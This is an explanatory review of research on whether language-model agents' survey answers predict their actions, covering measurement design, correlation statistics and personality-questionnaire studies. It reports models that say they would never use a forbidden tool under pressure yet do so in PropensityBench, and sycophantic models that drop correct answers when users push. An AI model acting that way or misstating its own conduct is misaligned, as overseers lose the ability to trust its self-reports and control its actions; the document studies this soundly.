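# Do language-model agents act as their survey answers say?

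## Survey answers, actions and roles: what is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that, on its own, only writes text, predicting one piece at a time what should come next. It becomes an *agent* when a developer connects it to another program that carries out the commands it writes, such as searching a database or paying a bill, and returns the results so that the model can write its next step. Researchers also use the word more loosely for any model that is given a role and asked to make decisions in it, even if nobody carries out those decisions. Many experiments on what agents prefer involve agents only in this looser sense.

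Agents of both kinds make choices that depend on preferences: how much risk to run, whom to favour, whether to spend money or keep it. A preference here is a regular tendency to pick one sort of option over another, whether or not the model wants anything. A researcher can ask the model directly what it prefers, values or would do, and its reply is a *survey answer*. The researcher can also build a task in which the preference matters and record the model's *action*, which is what it does in that task. Asking takes far less work, but it can replace observation only if answers match actions, and they may not. A *survey-action gap* is a systematic difference between the two, larger than noise in the measurements would explain.

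A model's response depends heavily on the prompt, the text it is given. A prompt can tell the model to speak and act in a *role*, or persona, which may be a character, an occupation or a demographic profile. Some roles are described in one line. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, told models that they were Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000 a year, and asked which of two women he liked. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used fuller profiles. Each included details such as a person's age, education, income and political views, plus randomly drawn values for five standard personality traits.

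When a model has been given a role, it is less obvious whose preference a survey measures. Without a role, the question "How willing are you to share?" is about the model, but it is about Peter if the prompt has just told the model that it is Peter. A researcher can also ask the model, outside the role, how such a person would behave. For example, Mannekote and colleagues asked a model which ages, degrees or political views go with more trust in others, then had the same model play people with those attributes.

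The questions come in several formats, mostly borrowed from questionnaires for people. On a rating scale, the agent gives a number, such as how willing it is to share money with a stranger, from 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, it picks between two values or two options. In a forecast, it estimates its own rate of behaviour, such as how many times out of 100 it would share. Only the forecast is in the same units as behaviour. If an agent forecasts 10 and then shares on 50 of 100 occasions, the forecast was wrong, but a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of sharing. Ratings can still show which of two agents would be expected to share more. Wording can also affect replies, so Gu and colleagues put each of their general questions in ten paraphrases and measured the strength of a preference by the proportion of replies that favoured a principle.

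### From a described choice to a tool call

Researchers use "action" to mean very different things, which can be ranked by how much happens because of what the model writes. Willingness to share money is a convenient preference to follow from the lowest rank to the highest.

The lowest level is the *vignette choice*, in which the model chooses between options in a described situation and nothing is carried out. For example, the prompt might describe a person with $10 who meets a stranger, and offer A, keep it all, or B, give half away. The model replies only with a letter. This differs from a pairwise survey question ("Which matters more to you, keeping your money or sharing it?") only by the few sentences that describe the situation. Many studies count vignette choices as actions, but comparing them with survey answers is close to comparing a specific questionnaire with a general one.

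Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios in which the model had to answer A or B. They treated the general answer as the model's stated preference and the scenario choices as its revealed preference. The probability of following a given principle shifted between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These large shifts are good evidence that a model's general answer is a poor guide to its answers about particular cases. They are much weaker evidence about conduct, since the models only answered questions. Some of the pairs are also odd. In one scenario, Peter chooses between two women, and the paired general question asks whether *people* put looks before money when they choose partners. A model could say no to that and still have Peter prefer the better-looking woman without contradicting itself. Another pair asks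 whether models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles, then has the model fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option. A researcher who blogs as lydianottingham, and who generally favours forced choices, objects to both pairs.

Advice to a user is a step closer to action than a survey answer. For example, a user might write that she received a $10 bonus, that a colleague who helped her got nothing, and that she wonders whether to split it. The model still produces only words, but she may act on them. The model may also recommend something other than what it would do with money of its own, so its advice can differ from its survey answer without either being false.

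Another kind of action is a move in an economic game, where rules turn the model's choice into a payoff. Mannekote and colleagues used the Trust Game, a standard laboratory game for people. The first player, the Trustor, starts with $10 and sends any part of it to the second player, the Trustee. The Trustee receives triple that amount and returns as much or as little of it as they like. If the Trustor sends $4, the Trustee receives $12. If the Trustee then returns $6, the Trustor ends with $12 and the Trustee with $6. The language model plays the Trustor in an assigned role and replies with the amount it sends, in whole dollars.

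The amount sent is a firmer measure than a letter A or B because it has a definite meaning under the rules. Still, the dollars are imaginary, and in the one-round version the model only reads a profile and some rules and then names a figure, which is more like a vignette than the word "game" suggests. The version with several rounds is further from a questionnaire because a Trustee with a fixed strategy responds each time, so the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier moves. Sending money in this game is partly generosity and partly a bet on getting more back, so a question about generosity alone would not quite correspond to it.

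The tool call is at the top of the ladder. It is a command that the model issues to other software and that changes something in its environment. Suppose an agent with access to a payment account is told to settle a group's expenses, and finds that one member has paid more than her share. It can transfer the excess to her or close the books without doing so. If it makes the transfer, the balance falls, and every later step starts from the lower balance. In an experiment the bank is normally a simulation, but the same command would move real money in a real one. The other big change is that the prompt no longer raises the question of sharing. On the lower rungs, the prompt states that sharing is at issue and lists the options. Here the agent has a different job to do, and it shows a willingness to share only if it notices the opportunity.

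lydianottingham lists three ways to elicit preferences from behaviour, and they fall at different heights. Realistic scenarios can be little more than vignettes. Game environments, among them Jiminy Cricket and Machiavelli, two collections of text-based games, record sequences of moves. Records of real use contain advice that users really asked for, and tool calls too where the model had tools, but mostly only the companies that run the models hold such records.

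The higher rungs more closely resemble what people usually want to predict, but they are not better measurements in every respect. An agent that fails to make the transfer may be stingy, or it may have misread the ledger or misused the payment tool, and the record of its actions may not show which. A vignette leaves hardly any room for such mistakes.

### What economists mean by stated and revealed preferences

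Many studies of language models borrow the terms *revealed preference* and *stated preference* from economics. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. Economists using this approach infer a consumer's preferences from what she buys, given what else she could have afforded. Stated preferences come from surveys that ask people what they would choose or pay. Economists rely on these surveys where there is no market to observe. For example, a clean river isn't sold in a market, so a government that wants to know how much the people nearby value one has to ask them. Economists worry that the answers may not match what people would actually do, because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

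Economists, then, distinguish stated from revealed preferences by whether the choice is hypothetical or real, not by whether the question is general or specific. Those who study stated preferences routinely describe detailed situations, have respondents choose among options, and call the results stated preferences. By that standard, the A/B choices that Gu and colleagues call revealed preferences are also stated preferences. Borrowing these terms also brings in the assumption that a chooser gives something up, as a shopper does when she buys, but it is unclear what, if anything, a model gives up when it sends eight imaginary dollars. "Survey answer" and "action" are safer terms, with "vignette choice" kept separate for the doubtful case of a choice made in a described situation.

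### LaPiere's hotels

People suspected that questionnaires mislead about conduct long before language models existed. Between 1930 and 1932, Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Chinese people. They called at 251 hotels, auto-camps, restaurants and cafés, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. According to the lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour*, 128 replied, of which 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. He also had replies from 128 places that the couple had never visited, and 113 of those said no, so the visits themselves are unlikely to explain the refusals.

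LaPiere's 1934 study does not prove that people say one thing and do another, although it looked like proof when it was published. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) recounts an objection that the psychologist Ronald Dillehay raised in 1973: the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the guests. If an owner wrote "no" and a desk clerk handed over a key, neither of them was being inconsistent. The letter also named a race, while the clerk saw two well-dressed, charming people who spoke unaccented English, usually with a white professor beside them. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) adds that politeness or the wish for money could have outweighed a real prejudice. And because nearly every establishment served the couple, the study could not show whether the more hostile replies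 came from the less welcoming places.

A narrower point survives, and it is probably the one LaPiere cared about. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that he had exposed a discrepancy between people's real tendency to act and their questionnaire answers, and that he mainly wanted to warn against treating those answers as the tendency itself.

Corey's 1937 study avoids Dillehay's objection to LaPiere's because the same people answered and acted. According to Ajzen and colleagues, Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester and then let them score their own tests. Their attitudes were virtually uncorrelated with their cheating.

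A researcher who surveys a language model without a role, and then watches it act as a hotel clerk, repeats LaPiere's problem even though the same model fills in the questionnaire and serves the guests. Gu and colleagues warn that if both happen in one conversation, the model tends to match its choice to its earlier answer, so they recommend a fresh session for each prompt. Sechrest (2010) writes in *Not all attitudes are created equal* that people's attitudes are themselves inferred from behaviour, so the comparison depends on what one counts as behaviour. This applies with more force to models, because a model's survey answer and its tool call are both text produced in response to a prompt. The difference is that software then acts on the tool call.

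### Why researchers survey agents

The most obvious reason to survey models instead of observing how they act is that surveys take less work. A question needs only one short reply, while the most involved agent tasks need a simulated environment, many steps and a way to score the result. Surveys also make it easy to compare models, because any number of them can be given the same questionnaire.

Social scientists give a model hundreds of roles and treat the results as a simulated population, hoping to save money on studies with human subjects. Mannekote and colleagues observe that researchers usually check such simulations only after paying for them. If researchers could learn from a few questions beforehand that a model will play older people as less trusting than expected, they could fix the problem or drop the project.

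Companies that deploy agents have a more practical interest. An agent that buys supplies or handles refunds has, in effect, an attitude to risk and fairness, and the company would like to know that attitude before it leads to losses. Gu and colleagues point out that people cannot realistically check every intermediate decision such an agent makes.

All these uses depend on whether an agent's answers predict its own actions. Much of the work on simulated populations has instead tested whether models' answers resemble those that people give in surveys. Suppose a model in the role of a retired teacher says she would send $6 in the Trust Game, and real retired teachers also say $6. If the model then plays the game in that role and sends $2, its answer was a bad prediction even though it matched the human answers. Another model might say $2 and send $2, in which case its answer would be an accurate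 prediction despite differing from what real retired teachers say.

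## How to test whether survey answers predict actions

Suppose a company wants to know how willing the payment agent from the earlier example is to refund an overpayment unprompted. To find out whether asking the agent is enough, a researcher has to ask it, count the unprompted refunds it makes across many group accounts, keep the two measurements from influencing each other, and compare the results using a rule chosen in advance.

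### Writing the question and the task

The researcher keeps this one preference the same and writes a range of situations in which it matters. The overpayment might be $5 or $500, the member might have complained or not noticed, and the account might be full or nearly empty. A single situation could show that the agent's answer was too high or too low, but not whether its answers rise and fall with its actions.

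Each situation needs a survey question and a matching task. The question can be a forecast, such as "Out of 100 cases like this, in how many would you refund the excess?" In the task, the agent gets a ledger, a payment tool and an instruction to settle the accounts, and software records whether it sends the refund. A few extra runs in which the user explicitly requests the refund help check whether the agent can send one. If it fails those too, it probably can't use the tool, and its other failures are poor evidence about its willingness.

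Scoring should involve as little judgement as possible. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared forecasts with behaviour for twelve model configurations on nine tests. In one test, the model worked at a simulated airline desk, and they counted a violation whenever it issued a command that the airline's policy forbade. They needed a model to judge open-ended replies, and they made sure that no model graded its own.

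The survey and the task must use the same model, role and background information. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and this setting should also match. Blandfort and Pawar treated one model with reasoning on and off as two separate models. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about misuse that it refused outright with reasoning off. Providers also change the models they serve, so the survey and the task should run around the same date.

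A task prompt is usually much longer than a survey question, so it is easy to give the agent different background information in each. If the ledger shows that the user is short of money and the question leaves this out, a mismatch between answer and action may only mean that the agent was working from different facts. But adding information doesn't necessarily close the gap. Mannekote and colleagues found that adding the rules of the Trust Game to their questions did not bring models' answers closer to what the models did in the game.

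Researchers should vary the wording of each question. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, wrote eight versions of each value question and eight of each choice between actions. They paraphrased the text, reordered its parts, changed the instructions for replying and switched the order of the two actions, then averaged the replies. Offering a neutral option can also change the result, so the researcher has to decide beforehand whether to include one.

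A researcher can paraphrase prompts fairly freely between the survey and the test of behavior, but should keep the setting the same, rather than survey an agent as an essay writer and then test it as a bookkeeper. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B chose between pairs of countries while writing in different settings, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Each comparison ran 20 times, with the order of the two countries balanced. Paraphrasing the prompts shifted the model's preferences far less than changing the setting did.

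Models also choose their words partly at random, so each measurement needs repeating. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so asking a question in ten different wordings is more informative than repeating it a hundred times. For the task, the temperature should match that of the deployed agent, because at a lower temperature an action the agent would take 60% of the time can occur close to 100% of the time.

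Finally, the researcher sets some situations aside and writes down the analysis before looking at them. Anyone who tries several phrasings and keeps the one that best matches behaviour will find some agreement by luck. Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings on a development set of situations, then scored the held-out situations once. In one of their methods, a second model wrote practice scenarios, and they observed how the tested model behaved in them. Showing the second model the real test items raised the correlation with behaviour by 0.22 on the development set but changed it by only −0.01 on the held-out situations.

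They had also committed to thirteen predictions before scoring the held-out situations. Nine were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong. A written plan for the payment agent would also have to cover details such as how to count a refusal to answer, a refund of the wrong amount, or a run that crashes halfway.

### Separate and shared contexts

A model's context is all the text it receives as input, including its own earlier replies. If the agent has just written that it would refund the money in 90 cases out of 100, that sentence becomes part of the prompt for the task. The main comparison therefore needs a fresh context for every question and every run of the task, as Gu and colleagues also advise.

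A model's earlier answer can change its later ones, even when nothing in the conversation asks it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested this by planting a yes or a no in a model's own previous turn and measuring how far this moved its answer to a different question. The effect depended on the model's size and training. Because the experimenter planted the answer, any shift must come from its presence in the context, whereas a model's own yes and its later action may both come from the same tendency.

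A model's earlier answer can affect its actions without making them more consistent with that answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) put each model's stated ranking of 16 values in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices improved modestly for a few small models, fell for many others, and fell consistently for the Claude models. The ranking may have helped so little because it is a vaguer guide to a particular choice than a yes to a similar question.

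A shared context is worth running as an extra condition, with the question and the task in both orders. Suppose the agent forecasts 90 refunds in 100 but gives only 50 when the question and the task are in separate contexts. If it gives 85 when the task follows the question in the same context, asking the question has changed its behaviour, and a researcher who used only that order would have reported close agreement. In the reverse order, an agent that has just withheld a refund might lower its forecast to 40 because the transcript shows what it did. Neither result would help the company predict what the agent does when it hasn't been asked for a forecast.

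### Agreement about what?

"Answers predict actions" can mean at least four different things, depending on what varies.

- Across situations for one agent. Does it make more refunds in the situations where it forecast more? This matters to a company deciding which transactions a person should check. Good agreement here could still come from general knowledge of how AI agents behave, which the same question about agents in general can help to check.
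- Across roles for one model. Do the personas that claim to be more generous give more away?
- Across models. Does the model that forecasts the most refunds make the most? A buyer choosing between models needs this one.
- Between changes. Suppose a developer adds "keep costs down" to the instructions, and the agent's forecast falls from 70 to 40 while its refunds fall only from 60 to 55. The survey has then greatly overstated the effect of the new instruction. An agent whose forecasts were always 30 points too low could still pass this test if they moved by the right amount.

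Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on another, and pooling the data can hide the difference. Suppose one agent forecasts that it will act 10% of the time in one situation and 20% in another, but the actual rates are 20% and 10%. A second agent forecasts 80% and 90%, and the actual rates are 90% and 80%. Each agent ranks its own two situations in the wrong order, but the correlation over all four pairs of numbers is 0.96 because the agent with the higher forecasts also acts more often.

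People show a similar pattern in *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, which reports on two laboratory tasks that both involve holding back an automatic response. People who made many errors on one task tended to make many on the other, but one person's errors on the two tasks rose and fell together much less closely, partly because the tasks measured those fluctuations poorly. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which momentary changes in a person's performance on one such task predicted snacking over the next hour, but differences between people did not.

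Comparing roles by rank can also mislead when there are few groups to rank. Mannekote and colleagues compared a model's ranking of groups, such as age groups, with their order in the game. For an attribute with only two levels, such as being a US citizen or not, the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so random guessing would get a perfect score half the time. They also compared the share of variation in the amounts sent that each attribute was expected to explain with the share it did explain. This second check is useful because a model may order the groups correctly but badly exaggerate the difference between them.

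### The formulas, with two examples

Let sᵢ be the rate that the agent states for situation i, aᵢ the rate at which it acts, n the number of situations, and s̄ and ā the two averages. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 that they lie exactly on a falling one. The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same formula applied to ranks, with tied values sharing their average rank. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of situation i, it simplifies to

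ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman correlation suits cases where answers and actions rise together but not in a straight line. The choice of correlation measure may matter little in practice. When Blandfort and Pawar rescored their results with Spearman, no method's average changed by more than 0.05.

Both correlations measure only whether the pattern is right. Two other formulas measure whether the numbers themselves are right:

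mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ|sᵢ − aᵢ|

signed bias = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − aᵢ)

The mean absolute error measures how far the agent's survey answers typically are from its actions. The signed bias is negative if the agent understates what it does and positive if it overstates it.

Here are two invented agents, with all rates in per cent.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Average |
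|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, stated | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| Agent A, observed | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| Agent B, stated | 48 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agent B, observed | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Agent A's stated rates rise by ten points whenever its observed rates do, so r = 1 and ρ = 1. But each stated rate is 40 points too low, so the bias is −40 points and the mean absolute error is 40 points. The survey therefore ranks situations correctly by how likely the agent is to give a refund, but a refund budget based on it would be far too small. If the shortfall were also 40 points in new situations, the company could add 40 points to every answer, but it would have to observe the agent to know that.

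For agent B, the stated rates differ from their average by −2, 2, 0 and 0, and the observed rates by 30, −30, 10 and −10. The products of these deviations sum to −120. The squared deviations sum to 8 and 2,000, and the square root of 8 × 2,000 is about 126.5, so r is about −0.95. The errors of −32, 32, −10 and 10 cancel out, so the bias is zero, but the mean absolute error is 21 points. Reporting only the bias would make agent B look perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts rank the situations in nearly the reverse of their observed order.

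There is also some reason to doubt that −0.95. It depends on differences of two points between forecasts, and the correlation formula doesn't adjust for how small they are. If the agent answered the same questions again with 51, 49, 50 and 50, the correlation would be 0.95.

Some studies sort both survey answers and actions into categories before comparing them, which can give surprising results. Shen and colleagues reduced each averaged response to "agree" or "disagree" and computed an F1 score, a common measure of how well two sets of labels match. Standard F1 doesn't count matches in the category coded as zero, which here was "agree". GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was only 0.564, although its stated values and chosen actions clashed in just 15.48% of cases. Using two categories also treats 49% and 51% as a mismatch but 51% and 99% as a match. Shen and colleagues recognised that this lost information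 and also reported the absolute differences.

When a preference has no natural rate, a simpler test is whether the option a model chooses most often in a survey is also what it does most often. *AgentHabit* (2026) used this test for 23 kinds of everyday behaviour, such as what an assistant does when it cannot satisfy all of a user's constraints. Each of 14 models answered each question ten times, with the options shuffled, by choosing the option that best described its usual behaviour. The models' most frequent answers only partly matched their most frequent actions.

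### How noise lowers a correlation

A low correlation can mean that answers don't predict actions, or that the researcher measured one of them badly. If the payment agent makes refunds half the time, the rate observed in 20 runs will have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which can easily change the ranking of situations whose true rates are close.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is real. Dang and colleagues give the formula for comparisons between people:

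reliability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + error variance)

When a study tests one agent across situations, the reliability calculation uses the variance between situations instead of the variance between individuals. Suppose the agent's true rates vary across situations with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 225. With 20 runs per situation, the error variance is roughly 125, so the reliability is 225/350, or about 0.64. With 80 runs, the error variance would fall to about 31 and the reliability would rise to 0.88.

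Unreliability in either measurement pulls the correlation towards zero:

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answers × reliability of actions)

Suppose the answers have a reliability of 0.81 and the actions 0.64. Even if the agent's stated and observed rates would be perfectly correlated without measurement error, the researcher should expect to see a correlation of only √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.36 by 0.72 gives a corrected correlation of 0.50.

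The noise ceiling is a related figure that allows only for noise in the actions. It is the correlation that a perfect predictor, with no noise of its own, could expect to reach. In the example it is √0.64 = 0.80. To estimate theirs, Blandfort and Pawar simulated 300 pairs of repeat measurements from each measured rate and its number of samples, calculated how well the members of a pair agreed, and took the square root. They left out any combination of model and test where the reliability of the actions was below 0.5, which means a ceiling below about 0.71. This rule used only the measured actions, so it couldn't favour one way of asking over another.

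A corrected correlation can also mislead, because dividing by a low reliability makes the result large and unstable. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found that the correction greatly inflated some correlations when tasks were unreliable. They repeat earlier advice to use it only if both reliabilities are at least 0.7. By that standard, the corrected correlation of 0.50 above is doubtful, since the reliability of the actions was only 0.64. It would be better to run the task more times or, if that isn't possible, to report the raw and corrected correlations together.

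Changes are harder to measure than rates because they combine the noise of two measurements. Blandfort and Pawar tested for discrimination by comparing how often a model approved applicants from one demographic group and from a baseline group. Even with 50 samples for each group, they had to drop five of the twelve model configurations because the noise was about as large as the real differences.

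The number of situations matters separately from the number of runs. With seven situations, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9, and with 33 situations the interval is still about 0.2 to 0.7. Blandfort and Pawar had between 7 and 33 held-out situations per test, so they relied on averages over many models and tests. Comparisons across models are even more limited, because there may be only a dozen models and some are variants of each other.

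### Why the behavioural test may be the weaker measure

Research on people gives reasons to be careful about treating actions as the truth and survey answers as guesses at it. Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and tasks. Most of the tasks paid real money. The questionnaires correlated with the tasks at 0.06 on average. When 109 of the participants returned six months later, their new results correlated with their earlier ones at an average of 0.68 for the questionnaires and 0.46 for the tasks.

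Noise doesn't explain the whole gap. With those two averages, the formula gives a divisor of about 0.56, which would raise the correlation from 0.06 to only about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained. The tasks also correlated with each other at only 0.08, so there was no single "revealed" attitude to risk for the questionnaires to predict. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* reports that fitting a formal model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities didn't help either.

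Dang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how psychologists design tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in green. Because nearly everyone shows the effect, experiments reproduce it easily but are poor at telling people apart. A safety test in which almost every model misbehaves has the same weakness. It may show clearly that models can misbehave and still be useless for finding out whether their survey answers predict which of them misbehave most.

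Tasks and questionnaires may also measure different things, even when both are reliable. Dang and colleagues point out that tasks often record how well people can do when they try, while questionnaires ask what they usually do. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that a task covers one short session, whereas even a questionnaire on recent behaviour may ask about several weeks.

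None of this shows that questionnaires are better than tasks in general. In *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation*, Friedman and Banich (2019) argue that researchers need both, and that it is "likely overstated" to claim surveys are better for studying individual differences. In Frey and colleagues' data, questionnaires correlated more strongly than tasks with smoking, drinking and other risky habits, but people reported those habits themselves, which gives questionnaires an advantage.

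Unlike people, language models don't get tired or remember the last session, so a researcher can restart a model from the same point and repeat the task as often as the budget allows. Repetition deals with random error, although long agent tasks may be too expensive to repeat many times. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts were stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but some of the behaviour was too noisy to use.

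Repeating a task doesn't help if another reasonable task gives a different result. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares questionnaire scores with behaviour when models make decisions in the first person, give advice or carry out tasks. The average gap between the two was 22.7 percentage points. But for the same model and trait, the highest and lowest of four behavioural scores differed by an average of 23.4 points. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the spread of four scores tends to be larger than the difference between two. Still, anyone who finds a 20-point gap between a survey and a task should run another task before attributing the gap to the survey.

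### When the agent always answers "never"

A model may well answer 0% in every situation when asked how often it would do something discreditable. Every sᵢ then equals the average s̄, so the numerator and denominator of the Pearson formula are both zero and the correlation is undefined rather than zero. Llama-3.3-70B answered this way when Blandfort and Pawar asked how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user insisted on a wrong one. They scored constant answers as zero by convention so that they could average over all models. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it gives the same score to answers that vary with no linear relationship to the actions and to constant answers, which contain no ordering to test.

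A constant answer can still be correct. In PropensityBench, a test that puts an agent under increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool, every model that Blandfort and Pawar questioned said it would never use the tool. This was true of GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, in all ten held-out situations. Other models gave the same answer but did use the tool. The correlations leave out the models that never used it, because a correlation can be calculated only when both answers and actions vary.

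Researchers should therefore report how many models gave constant answers, along with their mean absolute error and bias. A small error doesn't show that "never" is true, because an agent that says "never" but misbehaves in 3% of cases is off by only three points, and its answer doesn't help predict which cases those are. "Never" is also hard to confirm by observation, because an agent that does nothing wrong in 20 runs could still have a true rate of almost 14%.

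## Whether the question and the action concern the same preference

An agent can answer a survey accurately and still act in a way the answer didn't predict, because the question and the task concerned different preferences. Suppose the payment agent says it is generous, then closes an account without refunding an overpayment. "Generous" could mean patient with users, kind when giving advice or willing to waive fees, so the answer is weak evidence about whether the agent would issue a refund. Before concluding that answers don't predict actions, a researcher has to check that the survey asked about the action she observed.

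### The correspondence principle

In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that people's attitudes predict an act well only when the question and the act match in action, target, context and time. They called this match *correspondence*. For the payment agent, the action is sending a refund, the target is a member who has overpaid, the context is settling a group's accounts with a payment tool, and the time is the current settlement. The question "When you settle this group's accounts today, will you refund a member who has overpaid, even if nobody asks?" specifies all four, while "How generous are you?" specifies none. LaPiere's letter to the hotels matched the action but not the target.

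Answers to broad questions can predict the total of many different acts well, because the peculiarities of each situation tend to average out, but they predict any single act poorly. A study that compares a personality questionnaire with one task is therefore using the questionnaire to predict something it predicts poorly even in people.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite figures on how well people's self-reports predict their behaviour. Correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. For intentions, a 2001 meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner found a correlation with behaviour of about 0.47, and such meta-analyses range from roughly 0.25 to 0.50. An intention is a plan to act, so it is closer to the act than an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of the act. Even so, a correlation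 of 0.47 means that intentions account for only about 22% of the variation in what people do, compared with 4% for a trait that correlates at 0.20. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect language models' survey answers to match their actions perfectly.

Kocielnik and colleagues also give a broad question and a matched one for the same act, turning over cards in a game where each card can win or lose points. The broad one is "I see myself as someone who is cautious." The matched one is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." Someone who is cautious about money and health could agree with the broad statement and still turn over most of the cards, because only points are at stake.

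### Personality questionnaires and specific tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared broad questions with narrow tasks. They gave models two questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures self-control and the ability to pursue goals.

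The researchers compared six base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The further training made scores steadier for five of the six traits. It also made the traits correlate more as they do in people, with models that scored higher on self-regulation also scoring higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism. These results show only that a model's answers agree with each other, although a psychologist might take them as a sign that the questionnaires work on models.

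To compare answers with behaviour, Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-trained models, from a small Qwen model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on four tasks:

- Risk-taking. The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them.
- Social bias. The model matches words for two social groups, such as typically white and typically Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
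- Honesty. The model answers factual questions, half of them containing made-up names, and gives its confidence. It then reviews each answer and gives its confidence again. One score measures how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and another how well the two confidence ratings agree.
- Sycophancy, or giving in to a user's opinion. The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing view and can change its answer.

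Han and colleagues gave each model every task and questionnaire under 27 settings (three system prompts × three temperatures × three repeats). For each model and behavioural score, they used regression to estimate how behaviour changed with each trait, then checked whether the direction matched what psychologists have found in people. For instance, agreeable people tend to conform more, so a model should change its answers more often under the settings where it rates itself as more agreeable.

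About 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction seen in humans, where chance would give 50%. Across all associations, significant or not, agreement with the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Larger models agreed somewhat more often, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

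These results are good evidence against using a personality questionnaire to predict how a model will do on one of these tasks, but weaker evidence that models don't act as they say. A researcher who knew that an association ran opposite to the human one could still use it for prediction. If traits and behaviour were unrelated, about 5% of associations would be significant by chance, so 24% suggests that some were real. However, repeated runs of the same model aren't independent, which can inflate the figure.

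Another problem is that personality questionnaires are meant to tell people apart, whereas a regression for a single model compares that model with itself at different temperatures and with slightly different system prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues later gave 11 models, four of them from the earlier study, the same personality questionnaire twice under matching settings. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 for openness, 0.02 for extraversion, 0.03 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for agreeableness and 0.10 for neuroticism. When a model rated itself as slightly more agreeable than usual, this was mostly chance. Even if behaviour were measured perfectly, the highest correlation to expect would be √0.10, or about 0.32, with a reliability of 0.10, and 0.14 with a reliability of 0.02. Han and colleagues measured answers and behaviour in separate sessions, so their regressions for single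 models could hardly have found a strong relationship even if models with different personalities did behave differently.

Comparing models with each other is a fairer test of the questionnaires, and Kocielnik and colleagues made eight such comparisons across their 11 models. Only two gave significant results. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, as psychologists would expect from people, but the relationship between openness and social bias was the opposite of the expected one.

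Han and colleagues also assigned personas to create larger differences in personality. They described the model in words typical of an agreeable or a self-regulated person, using three prompting methods from earlier research, and tried to tell from its scores whether it had a persona. This was easy with the questionnaire scores. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 37 to 81. An equal rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.38, where 1 means no effect, and the result was significant for only some of the prompting methods. Risk-taking did not predict the self-regulated persona. That persona did raise self-rated self-regulation, but it raised conscientiousness even more and lowered agreeableness and openness.

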